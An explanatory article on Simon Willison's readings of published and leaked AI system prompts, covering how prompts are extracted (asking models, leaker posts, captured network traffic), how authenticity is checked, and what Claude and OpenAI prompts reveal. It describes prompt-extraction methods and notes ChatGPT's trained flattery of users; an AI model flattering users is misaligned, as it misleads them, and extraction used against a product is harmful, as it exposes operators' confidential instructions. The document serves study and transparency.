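# Simon Willison's readings of AI system prompts, published and leaked

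## What system prompts are and how Willison obtains them

Simon Willison is an independent programmer who has written a blog since 2002. Since 2023 he has also used it to collect and annotate system prompts, the instructions that AI companies place ahead of a conversation to tell a chatbot how to behave. Users do not normally see them. According to *About me*, Willison co-created the web framework Django and created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line program for working with language models. He also discloses there that he has taken no money from AI vendors except a fee from OpenAI for attending a GPT-5 preview, though vendors often give him early access and free credits.

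Willison (2025) created the tag "system-prompts" on 19 July 2025 and applied it to 41 existing posts. The tag's page showed 55 posts in August 2026, and a later copy shows 57. Some of these posts quote prompts from outside the big companies' chatbots, such as one from a research project or one that a journalist wrote to sort political fundraising emails.

### What the model receives

A language model works by continuing a text. A system prompt is the part of that text that a company or developer places before the user's first message. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the prompts of 88 commercial AI products, contrasts it with the user prompt, which a person types while using the product. Users don't see the system prompt, which recurs in every conversation.

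Suppose a passenger asks a railway company's chatbot whether the 9:15 to Leeds is on time. The company's software puts a system prompt before the question and sends both to the model. The prompt's opening lines identify the model as the railway's assistant, give the date as 4 May, and include instructions to keep answers short and never promise refunds. Next is a tool description, the part of a system prompt that lists the model's tools and explains when and how to use them. Here it describes a tool for looking up trains, which the model should use for any question about delays. The model first outputs a request to look up the 9:15. The software runs the search and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model then writes the answer that the passenger reads. When the passenger asks another question, the model receives all of this text again, with the system prompt still at the top.

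Programmers may submit these parts separately, but, as Willison noted of OpenAI's models in November 2023, the system joins them into a single stream of tokens (word fragments). The company's instructions are therefore in the same text as the user's question, and the model can copy from them as it can from the rest of that text.

Real tool descriptions vary widely in length. In May 2025 Drew Breunig analysed a leaked prompt of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Its "web_search" tool has a three-word description, which says that it searches the web, and one required input, the query. The description of the Google Drive search tool in the same prompt runs to more than 1,700 words. Breunig estimated that nearly 80% of the whole prompt dealt with tools.

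Companies also use the prompt to supply facts that came too late for training. The prompt that Breunig analysed gave October 2024 as Claude's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data covers little or nothing. It also stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August 2026, contains a longer example. In it, Anthropic explains that it suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, and that this notice is Claude's only source of information about these events.

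Training changes the numerical weights inside a model. It is slower than editing a system prompt, which leaves the weights alone and affects the model only while it is in the text the model is given. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to the company's account, which Willison summarised on 2 May, the fault probably arose in training, from a combination of changes including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, and began restoring the earlier model on the Monday.

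Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that the prompts for its website and apps do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers' own programs use Claude. Anthropic's apps insert those prompts, but a developer's program bypasses the apps and sends its own system prompt or none. OpenAI, however, appears to add a short hidden prompt to GPT-5 even through the API. The same model can therefore seem to have different abilities in an app and through the API. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's published prompt instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind", and Willison wondered whether the same model might handle faces better through the API.

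### Where the texts come from

The simplest source of a system prompt is the company that wrote it. On 26 August 2024 Willison reported that Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts for its chat products, covering Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each dated 12 July 2024. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, Alex Albert, who led Anthropic's developer relations, announced the change on X and promised to log later changes. Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell had already posted and explained the Claude 3 prompt in March 2024.

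When a company publishes a prompt, readers know who wrote it, but the text may be only part of what the company uses. Anthropic now says that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other versions, which it does not publish. An earlier wording of Anthropic's *System prompts* page did not say this, so readers could easily have assumed the published text was complete.

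Other people's leaks fill some of the gap. Ásgeir Thor Johnson persuaded Claude to write out the prompt that Breunig analysed, and Willison quoted it via Breunig on 8 May 2025. It was 16,739 words long, compared with 2,218 for the prompt of OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Getting Claude to write it out caused complications, so Johnson posted several versions, some tidied for human readers and one that he considered closest to the original. Anyone who works from such a leak therefore also relies on the collector's editing. Willison used leaked text again later that month, for the tool descriptions that Anthropic had left out of its published Claude 4 prompts.

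Willison often gets a system prompt by just asking the model for it. On 29 July 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode, a ChatGPT feature for learners, and said that it ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and other education specialists. Willison asked ChatGPT for the instructions, and it gave them to him. They tell the model to find out the learner's goals or school grade and to guide the learner with questions and hints. The main rule is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM". He remarked that OpenAI seemed to have mostly stopped trying to keep its prompts secret. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, however, appeared to withhold its prompt that same month.

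Open-source software includes its system prompts in the code, so there is no need to ask for them. Google released Gemini CLI, a programming assistant that runs in a terminal, with its full source code on 25 June 2025, and Willison found the core system prompt in one of the files. In it, Google instructs the model to add code comments sparingly and to use them to explain why the code does something rather than what it does. Willison called the prompt "extremely accurate and concise documentation" of the tool. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, is closed source, but it runs on the user's own machine and sends its prompts over the network. In June 2025 Willison recorded this traffic with a program by Mario Zechner and could read instructions that Anthropic had chosen not to publish.

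The last source is the installed program. In February 2025, Willison heard that Windsurf, a code editor from the company Codeium, contained an odd prompt. *Leaked Windsurf prompt* describes how he installed the editor, searched one of its files for a word he expected to find, and found the text. The prompt casts the model as an expert coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment" and offers it a billion dollars for good work.

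### How to tell whether a text is genuine

A system prompt that a model writes out could be invented, since language models produce plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) about many things, including themselves. Prompts taken from source code, program files or recorded traffic don't carry this risk. On 4 November 2024, Willison obtained the part of the ChatGPT prompt that covered web search and the user's location. He was confident in it because, in his experience, "LLMs don't hallucinate their system prompts"; they are very good at repeating earlier text from the same conversation. Copying such text is easier for a model than recalling a fact from training.

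Willison also checked the system prompt for OpenAI's study mode by trying a few ways to extract it, and each returned the same result. The text fits what OpenAI had said publicly about the feature.

In the 2024 episode, another user, Dominik Peters, got ChatGPT to produce an IP address that was apparently in its system prompt. Willison could not reproduce this, and he wrote that he never figured it out.

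Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested the idea behind these checks in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). They worked with models whose prompts they knew, and used agreement between attempts to estimate whether a recovered text was right. Of the texts they rated as very probably genuine, more than 90% were genuine for five of the six models they report on in detail, and 80% for the sixth, a small model called Alpaca-7B. This supports Willison's rule of thumb, but the models date from 2023 and the prompts were much shorter than the 16,739 words of Johnson's leak.

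The same researchers compared a text they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with the prompt that Askell had posted. Their attempts all agreed, but each lacked three of the posted sentences and contained an extra one about Claude being unable to open links or videos. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after Askell posted it. They were almost certainly right about the extra sentence, because their extracted text is dated 13 March 2024 and Willison's blog quotes Albert as saying that Anthropic added that line in mid-March. Albert's remark does not explain the three missing sentences. Anthropic may have removed them, but the model may also have skipped them each time, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that a text is complete.

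The wording of an extracted prompt may also be inexact. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a Claude Code prompt, recovered through repeated attempts that agreed with each other, with a copy from the program's own files. The two matched closely in meaning (0.94 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1) but not word for word. This is good enough for a reader who wants the gist of a company's policy, but less so for one who bases an argument on a single phrase, as Willison sometimes does.

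Independent copies offer a further check. The people who run public collections of leaks told Lin and colleagues that they extract each prompt several times in separate chats before accepting it. The researchers then looked for a second copy of each of their 88 prompts in other collections and found one for 50. They measured overlap as

overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of copy A + length of copy B)

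so that identical texts score 100%. Of the 50, 22 scored above 70%, and only 8 were nearly identical. Low scores do not prove forgery. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters and another, with full tool descriptions, had 237,000; even if the longer contained every word of the shorter, the overlap could not exceed about 60%. High scores have a weakness of their own, since one collector may have copied from another. The remaining 38 prompts rest on the collectors' word.

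Repetition alone is not enough reason to trust what a model says about itself. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026) reports that six types of model, under the same line of questioning, kept producing detailed and consistent descriptions of their own internal design, but nothing in the experiments showed those designs to be real. System prompts are a different case because the prompt is in the conversation for the model to copy, while a description of its internal design usually is not. Still, a model can be consistently wrong about itself, so long passages repeated word for word are much better evidence than an account that matches only in outline.

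### Genuine, but unused or untrue

The Windsurf text is authentic, since Willison found it in the shipped program. After he published it, Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, replied that it was "purely for r&d" and that the company did not use it in production. If so, the text shows what someone at Codeium had tried, not how the editor handled customers' requests. Collections of leaked prompts have a milder form of this problem. Lin and colleagues concede that they cannot confirm that their copies match what companies now run, because companies revise prompts often.

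A prompt in active use can also contain false statements about the model. In April 2024, an unexplained model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Its system prompt seemed to identify it as ChatGPT, "based on the GPT-4 architecture", with a knowledge cutoff of November 2023. Willison quoted this but cautioned that prompts only influence how a model behaves and "aren't guaranteed to contain truthful information". He guessed that the model was a preview of some kind of GPT-4.5. In early May, an error message that exposed details of the platform behind the model confirmed that it belonged to OpenAI.

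A month earlier he had found developers admitting this about their own prompt. Databricks had released a model called DBRX, along with the source code of a demonstration. The system prompt in that code included a statement that the model's training had used no copyrighted books, song lyrics or news articles. In a comment just above, the programmers wrote that this was "likely not entirely accurate". They had kept it because the model tended to assume that everything it knew about had been in its training data, and the line made its answers about itself more accurate.

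## The annotated reading of the Claude 4 prompt

Willison (2024) highlighted four passages from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt on the day he reported that Anthropic had begun publishing its prompts. The first tells Claude to think step by step through maths and logic problems. The second tells it to help people express widely held views regardless of its own views, and not to claim to be presenting objective facts. The third, the "face blind" rule, bars Claude from identifying people in photographs. If the user names the person, Claude may discuss whoever has that name but must not confirm that the picture shows them. The fourth bans opening a reply with "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" or "Sure!", and later repeats the ban on "Certainly".

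Willison wrote that prompts can act a little like documentation that "the providers never thought to publish elsewhere". He saw the ban on "Certainly" as one of the parts that hint at an annoying habit Anthropic had tried to correct.

Anthropic's Amanda Askell later confirmed his guess about "Certainly". Lex Fridman asked her in a November 2024 podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, why the ban had disappeared from the prompt. She replied that the model had picked up the habit in training. She had listed so many words because the model would otherwise replace one affirmation with another. Anthropic then improved the training and no longer needed the line.

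The line about objective facts corrects a side effect of the prompt as well as a habit of the model. By her account, she had wanted the model to be more neutral, but early versions of the passage made it talk about how objective it was, so she added the words to stop that. The face-blind rule may not correct an error at all. Willison noted that a similar rule for OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, forbids identifying people even if the model can do it.

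### Two rules of reading

*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025), published on 25 May, turned these remarks into a method. It goes through the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost paragraph by paragraph. Willison treats a system prompt as "a sort of unofficial manual" that users can read to learn what the product does and how to get more from it. He also compares it to a warning sign, which makes people suspect that somebody once did something very stupid there. By this comparison, a prompt often lists things the model used to do before the company told it to stop.

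The manual rule concerns the current product, so a user can check it by trying the product. The warning-sign rule usually needs confirmation from the company, because it concerns the past behaviour of a model that outsiders may never have seen. Askell described a process that would produce such a list in a passage Willison quoted in December 2024. She advised developers to collect test messages on which the model fails, look for a prompt that fixes them, then find messages where the model misapplies the new prompt and fix those too. By "fails" she meant that the default behaviour "isn't what you want", which covers a company's preferences as well as mistakes.

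### What he found in the published part

The prompt defines a minor as anyone under 18, or anyone older who counts as a minor in their region. Willison pointed out that Anthropic relies here on what the model has learned about different countries.

Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse requests about weapons and malicious code "even if the person seems to have a good reason for asking". Willison loved this phrase and read it as an attempt to preempt jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to break its rules. Breunig compared the Claude 4 prompt with the one for its predecessor, Claude 3.7, and found that the rule on malicious code was new. Anthropic may have added it because it expected more requests for malicious code with a model that was better at programming, rather than because of any past misconduct by Claude.

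Under the next paragraph of the prompt, by contrast, Claude should assume that an ambiguous message has a lawful purpose if it could have one. Willison read this as a check on excessive caution, and it looks like the repair step in Askell's procedure, though nobody at Anthropic has said so. A later passage makes an exception for anyone who seems to have bad intentions, especially towards children, the elderly or people with disabilities. Willison laughed out loud at the instruction that Claude should not explain its refusals because this "comes across as preachy and annoying".

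Anthropic also asks Claude to provide emotional support alongside accurate medical or psychological information. Claude should not encourage addiction, unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise, or harsh self-criticism, and should not write anything against a person's best interests even if asked. Willison connected this with the growing use of chatbots as personal therapists. That inference about users is plausible, but the instruction doesn't show how common such conversations are or how Claude had handled them before.

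Two instructions concern what Claude says about itself. One is to answer innocuous questions about its preferences as if they were hypothetical, without mentioning this. Willison had once found the idea of a model with preferences "horrifying". He changed his mind after reading Anthropic's essay *Claude's Character*, which argues that models acquire biases in training anyway, and that training them to deny having opinions would make them seem more objective than they are. The other instruction is to treat consciousness, experience and emotion as open questions. Willison guessed that Anthropic thought it best for Claude to be "a little bit coy". By October 2025 Anthropic had published a longer prompt for the same models, with an instruction to answer such questions by describing observable behaviour rather than inner experience.

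The warning-sign rule works best on matters of style. Anthropic tells Claude not to use lists "in chit chat", then discourages bullet points in reports and explanations for a whole paragraph, and returns to the subject later. Willison concluded that language models strongly tend to answer with lists. He took a limit of one question per reply as a hint that Claude had been too pushy. The May 2025 prompt tells Claude to reply normally to rude users and point them to the "thumbs down" button, but by that November Willison was quoting a new line that allows Claude to insist on kindness.

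The prompt's last paragraph forbids Claude to open by calling a question good, great, fascinating or anything else positive. Willison saw in it an attempt to restrain sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, and he mentioned ChatGPT's trouble with it a few weeks earlier. Breunig went further and called the line "clearly inspired" by that episode, which in his view came too late for Anthropic to train against the behaviour. Neither had confirmation from Anthropic, but if Breunig is right, the line responds to another company's problem and is poor evidence that Claude itself flattered people unusually often.

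Willison also compared the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 prompts using a diff, which lists the words added and removed between two texts. Apart from the description of each model, the prompts differed by one full stop, so a reader can't tell from these instructions which model had which habit.

### The election notice and the two cutoff dates

Anthropic states in the prompt that Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris in November 2024 and is the current president. Willison suggested that models had learned over the years to contradict Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, so Anthropic now had to state the 2024 result forcefully. In the Claude 3.7 prompt that Breunig analysed, a similar line supplied news from after the model's cutoff. That explanation is weaker for Claude 4, whose stated cutoff is the end of January 2025, after the inauguration. Anthropic may have kept the line from the older prompt as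 a precaution.

The notice ends with an instruction not to bring up the election unless it is relevant. According to Willison, a classic problem with system prompts is that models tend to talk about what is in them, because a long prompt often overwhelms the user's short first message.

Willison was puzzled that the prompt gave a cutoff of January 2025 when Anthropic's public comparison table gave March 2025 for both models. He guessed, with a "maybe", that Anthropic understated the date on purpose so that Claude would not answer confidently from incomplete early information about February and March. The prompt's description of January as the "reliable" cutoff fits his guess, and both dates could then be true. Anthropic's published prompt doesn't explain the choice.

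### The leaked tool descriptions

Willison read the unpublished part of the prompt in a copy that a well-known leaker, who goes by Pliny, had posted a few days earlier. The copy began with the same material as the published prompt, which is good evidence that the rest was real too. Willison wished Anthropic would release the rest itself.

Willison counted 6,471 tokens in the search instructions alone, using his own tool, which relies on Anthropic's counting service. These instructions are the best case for the manual rule. Claude should answer from its own knowledge where the facts are stable and search at once where they change quickly. For research questions it should make between 2 and 20 tool calls: 2 to 4 for a simple comparison, 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources, and 10 or more for a report. Complex requests that include words such as "deep dive", "comprehensive" or "evaluate"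 call for at least five. Willison concluded that a user who asks for a "deep dive" should get that many. He did not report testing this, so it is evidence only of what Anthropic asked for. He also wrote once that Claude can run "up to 5" searches, but the leaked text has "over 5".

Breunig compared the same instructions with the older ones, under which Claude 3.7 was to *offer* a search when one might help, and noted that Claude 4 was to search without asking. He inferred that Anthropic had more confidence in its search tool and that more people were using Claude to look things up. He guessed that the second reason mattered more, though only Anthropic had the usage figures that could settle it.

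A surprising amount of the search section is about copyright. Claude may include one quotation of fewer than 15 words per reply. It must not reproduce song lyrics in any form, even encoded, or write summaries of 30 words or more that could replace the original. If a user asks whether something is fair use, Claude should define the term and explain that it is not a lawyer. It should "never apologize or admit to any copyright infringement", even when accused. In one example, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" in a design for a daughter's birthday party, and Claude offers an original poem about ice princesses instead. Willison quoted nearly all of these rules, noted the third appearance of "not a lawyer", and joked about the wrath of Disney.

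The prompt may repeat its copyright instructions so often because Claude kept copying. Breunig had reasoned this way about the Claude 3.7 prompt, whose repeated reminders not to search for familiar topics suggested to him a habit that was hard to remove. Another possible reason is that a single copyright failure could be expensive. Willison had made a similar guess in January 2025, when he found lyrics listed beside weapons and gambling in the Operator prompt. He reasoned that the music industry is quick to sue and that the models' training data almost certainly includes unlicensed lyrics.

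The final large block covers artifacts, small web applications that Claude writes and displays beside the chat. Anthropic asks for bold design and suggests checking whether a page would make someone "stop scrolling and say 'whoa'". Claude must not store data in the browser, because artifacts that try to do so fail. It also must not use CapsuleGeometry, a shape from the graphics library Three.js, because artifacts load release 128 of the library and the shape was added in release 142. This last rule is so specific that Anthropic almost certainly added it after a program broke.

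The prompt then lists the code libraries that artifacts can load and states in capitals that no others are available. Willison knew this was wrong because he had run artifacts that used Pyodide, which lets Python programs run in a browser, and had seen it among the sources that Anthropic's security settings permit. Anyone who relied on the prompt as a manual would have thought that artifacts couldn't use Pyodide, and Claude, which receives the same list, might have told users the same.

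### The instructions that Anthropic removed

The Claude 3.7 prompt contained two instructions that are missing from the Claude 4 prompt. When counting letters or words, Claude was to number each one before answering. When given a classic puzzle, it was to first quote every condition word for word, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Willison (2025) had quoted both instructions on 8 May, and he now tested whether the new models could manage without them.

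Willison asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", a question language models often got wrong. It answered correctly both in Anthropic's app and through the API without a system prompt. Then he tried a riddle altered by Riley Goodside. In the original, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "he's my son", but is not the boy's father. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Goodside's version states that the surgeon is male and is the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. In both the app and the API, Claude replied that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then added the old puzzle instruction back as a system prompt, but Claude still failed until he had prodded it many more times.

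These are very few trials. Askell made the general point to Fridman: someone who tries a prompt 4 or 10 times may discover that it works only half the time, and that an earlier success was luck. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt. Then

chance of two correct answers in a row = *p*²

A model that is right only half the time will pass both attempts a quarter of the time, and the chance of passing both falls below 5% only when the model's accuracy is under about 22%. The two correct answers Willison got therefore rule out little more than a model that nearly always miscounts. "Strawberry" is also so well known as an example that a model could have learned the answer without learning to count.

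His failed trials are more informative, because one wrong answer is enough to show that the model could still fall for an altered riddle after Anthropic dropped the instruction against it. The last trial is weaker evidence about the instruction itself, because the model would still fail half the time with a hint that raised its success rate from 10% to 50%.

In May 2025 Breunig called such lines "hotfixes", quick instructions used until a company can make a more lasting fix. When the Claude 4 prompt appeared, he reported that all of them were gone, asked the strawberry question himself, and got a correct answer. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost certainly" dealt with the old faults in training. Askell's account of "Certainly" confirms one case in which an instruction was dropped after training fixed the fault. She also described system prompts as a faster but less robust way to patch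 problems.

Still, Breunig claimed too much. His own list of hotfixes in the Claude 3.7 prompt included the line about Trump being president, which is still in the Claude 4 prompt. Claude 4 also failed the riddle, which shows that a fault can outlast the instruction meant to prevent it. Anthropic may have dropped the puzzle line because it seldom worked, or because few users set trick riddles and the line took up space. A removed instruction is therefore a reason to test the model again.

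### Goblins at OpenAI

The warning-sign rule can also be applied to prompts from outside Anthropic. On 28 April 2026 Willison (2026) quoted, without comment, an instruction from OpenAI to its coding agent Codex, for use with the model GPT-5.5. It told Codex never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant to the user's request. By Willison's rule, the instruction suggests that somebody at OpenAI had seen the model mention such creatures too often.

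OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published the next day, explained that the company's models had been putting creatures into their metaphors more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

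OpenAI had trained the "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal, a score that makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earns it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen "Nerdy". OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped reinforce it. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added the instruction.

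So the rule gave the right answer, and Breunig's idea of a temporary fix also applies. The instruction even matches OpenAI's diagnosis. It lists raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, the other creatures OpenAI had identified as tics, and leaves out frogs, since most mentions of them turned out to be legitimate. But nobody could have worked out the cause from the instruction. A reader might as easily have blamed fantasy novels in the training data or an internet trend. OpenAI considered an internet trend and rejected it because the mentions clustered so heavily in one personality. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines removed, so anyone can run the same request many times with and without them.

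## Comparing versions of a prompt

In May 2025, Willison compared the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 prompts, which Anthropic had released together. Comparing prompts from different dates can show when a policy changed, but Anthropic's archive made this awkward because the company kept every prompt on a single page for a long time.

### Building the history

In April 2026 Willison had Claude Code turn that page into a Git history. Programmers use Git to track changes to files. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, carries a date, and Git can produce a diff showing what changed between any two commits. Willison explained in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026) that the history has separate files for each model and model family. Each commit is back-dated to when Anthropic published that version of the prompt. Git's "blame" command can then find the commit that introduced a given line.

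By September Anthropic had given each model its own page, and Willison had Claude Fable 5.1 build a much better version. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes the new GitHub repository, claude-system-prompts. Some files follow a model family, such as Opus or Haiku, from release to release. Others follow a single model, because Anthropic sometimes revises a prompt without releasing a new model, as it did twice for Opus 4. An automated job now runs daily, so the history can grow with each release. By November the newest models were Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that gives the prompts in English.

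The older commits depend on Anthropic's archive as it stood when Willison copied it. If Anthropic had corrected an old entry before then, the history would show the corrected text under the original date. There is no sign that this happened, and the daily job makes any future corrections easier to catch.

Diffs are tiring to read, so the job also sends each one to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for a bulleted summary. Willison picked Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts when their contents might influence its opinions. Claude still has some influence, since Fable 5.1 wrote the instructions telling Luna to report new, dropped, loosened or surprising rules and skip typo fixes, product lists and cutoff dates. Luna's five-point summary of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 leaves out a ban on the word "genuinely" and a new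 instruction to keep answers brief, both of which Willison discussed in his own post. The summaries help readers decide which diffs to open, but they don't replace reading them.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Willison first used the history for *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), which compares prompts from 5 February and 16 April 2026. Anthropic had greatly expanded the section on child safety. Once Claude refuses a request on those grounds, it must treat all later requests in the conversation with "extreme caution". Anthropic also added a passage on users who show signs of disordered eating. Claude should give them no numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, even to help them set healthier goals. Under both rules, the same question can get a different answer depending on what the user wrote earlier.

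Another addition lets Claude decline to give a yes-or-no or one-word answer about a contested issue or public figure, and explain why a short answer would be inappropriate. Willison connected it to a popular trick in which people force a model into a one-word answer, then share the screenshot.

Anthropic also wanted Claude to act before asking questions. If a request leaves out minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt. It should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information, such as a forgotten attachment. It should try its own tools, such as search or a calendar, before asking the user to look something up. When a user wants to end the conversation, Claude should not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn". Willison read this last rule as an attempt to make Claude less pushy.

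Most of these rules lasted. The ones on child safety, disordered eating, short answers and departing users appear in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the page for the June prompt. The section on acting before asking is gone, except for a short line telling Claude to try to address an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model or moved the section to the unpublished tool instructions.

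The Opus 4.7 prompt also no longer included the line stating that Donald Trump is president. Willison attributed this to the model's new cutoff of January 2026. His explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the Claude 4 prompt included the line even though that model's cutoff was also after the inauguration.

The notice about export controls, which Willison quoted on 9 August 2026, is a clearer example of a line that depends on a cutoff date. It was in the Opus 5 prompt by 24 July, and Anthropic had not changed its wording by 9 November. Willison said it keeps Claude from giving incorrect answers about the suspension of the two models. It also includes a policy that Claude should discuss the controls as it would any other current political topic, without sharing personal opinions. Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, before the suspension began. The published prompt for Fable 5.1, whose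 cutoff is the end of June, has no such notice.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

The largest addition to the Fable 5.1 prompt concerns copyright. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the page, forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. It also rules out several specific workarounds, including requests for only the last lines and lyrics that a user pastes in one line at a time as "their own song". Once Claude has refused a request, it must also refuse reworded versions. Claude may reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but it must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not on what the user says.

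Anthropic applies the same ban to pictures that Claude draws by writing code. Claude must not draw a known character, whatever the pose, colours or style. In the prompt's example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the video-game character Sonic, declines in one sentence, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and got the axolotl, in almost the same words. This shows that Fable 5.1 will follow an example in its prompt, but asking for a different character would have tested the rule better. Willison thought Anthropic might not have worried about pictures before because it has no specialist image model, and that Fable may now draw well enough with code for this to matter.

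The change to the rule on illegal drugs is smaller than it looks, because Fable 5 already had instructions to withhold doses, timing and combinations while still giving life-saving information. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists examples of that information, such as overdose signs and dangerous interactions, and lets Claude refer people to three outside websites: DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki. Willison ran a script over every other prompt on record and found no web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites.

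Comparing prompts within one model family can make a change look newer than it is, so a reader who wants to date a policy has to check the other families too. The sentences that ask for brevity and ban "genuinely" were already in the Opus 5 prompt on 24 July 2026, but a comparison with the Fable 5 prompt makes them look like additions from September.

Anthropic's tests give some evidence that these instructions affect what Claude does. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the chat prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations, compared with the API without a system prompt. The tests measured the instructions together, so they don't show the effect of any one line.

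### What a leaked copy adds

Drew Breunig compared the same two prompts five days after Willison, in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026). He used a copy from Johnson's collection of leaks, so he could see changes in the parts that Anthropic doesn't publish.

One of these changes was to the search instructions. For Fable 5, Anthropic had recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks and five to ten for deeper research. Fable 5.1's prompt replaces these numbers with one sentence: "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suggested that newer models follow instructions more closely, and that Claude may have been taking the numbers too literally. He connected this with complaints that detailed instructions written for older models gave poor results with Fable and Opus 5. The reviewer Mike Taylor,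 for instance, got much better slides from Fable after deleting a good part of his instructions. Breunig also said that Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for search. Users can no longer tell from the prompt how many searches to expect, as Willison had done with Claude 4.

Anthropic's list of sensitive financial details now specifies that salaries and savings balances count, but rent and loan payments do not, and Claude may store them. Breunig took the longer definition as a hint that people increasingly use Claude for tasks involving such details, and that the old wording had caused enough incidents to justify a rewrite. That is possible, but a few serious complaints could have led to the same edit.

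He was also struck by a deletion from the published part. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic writes that Claude does not want to foster over-reliance on itself, and bars it from thanking people merely for reaching out and from asking them to keep talking. The Fable 5.1 prompt omits this paragraph. Breunig's best-case explanation was that the old rule had ended conversations too abruptly, and his worst was that it had reduced use of the product. Training could also have made the rule unnecessary. Anthropic did not abandon the policy altogether, since it kept the rule against asking departing users to stay.

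Breunig is less convincing on style. He called Fable 5 and Opus 5 "terrible writers" that compress bulleted lists into dense paragraphs, and partly blamed a prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. That explanation fits Fable 5, but the published Opus 5 prompt of 24 July already allows bullets wherever they make complex material clearer. If both models write the same way, their training is a more likely cause.

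### The instruction for rude users

Anthropic has rewritten one short instruction several times since Claude 4, and the published versions look like this:

| Prompt | How Claude should treat rude or abusive users |
|---|---|
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Reply normally and mention the "thumbs down" button |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No need to apologise; may insist on "kindness and dignity" |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | May still insist on kindness; if abuse develops, stay polite, give one warning, and then end the conversation if necessary |
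| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | No need to apologise; do not become more submissive; stay on the problem |

Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had also added the November wording to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts, so it was probably a general policy rather than a fix for one model. The Fable 5 prompt mentions a tool called end_conversation, which lets Claude act on that wording by closing the chat. By Fable 5.1, the published text no longer included the tool or the permission to insist on kindness, though Anthropic still writes that Claude "deserves respectful engagement".

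Anthropic does not explain these edits. It may have made them out of concern for Claude's welfare, or to keep Claude's answers reliable, since a model that becomes submissive when users insult it may also accept their factual errors.

When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the missing tool for ending conversations, it described rules for using it, although the diff alone suggests that Anthropic had stopped Claude from ending abusive conversations. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude should try several times to redirect the conversation and then give a clear warning. It may end the chat only if the abuse continues.

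When Willison asked where these rules came from, the model replied that they were in a separate layer, and that Anthropic adds blocks of instructions after the core prompt for whichever features are switched on, including memory, web search and artifacts. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remained unpublished.

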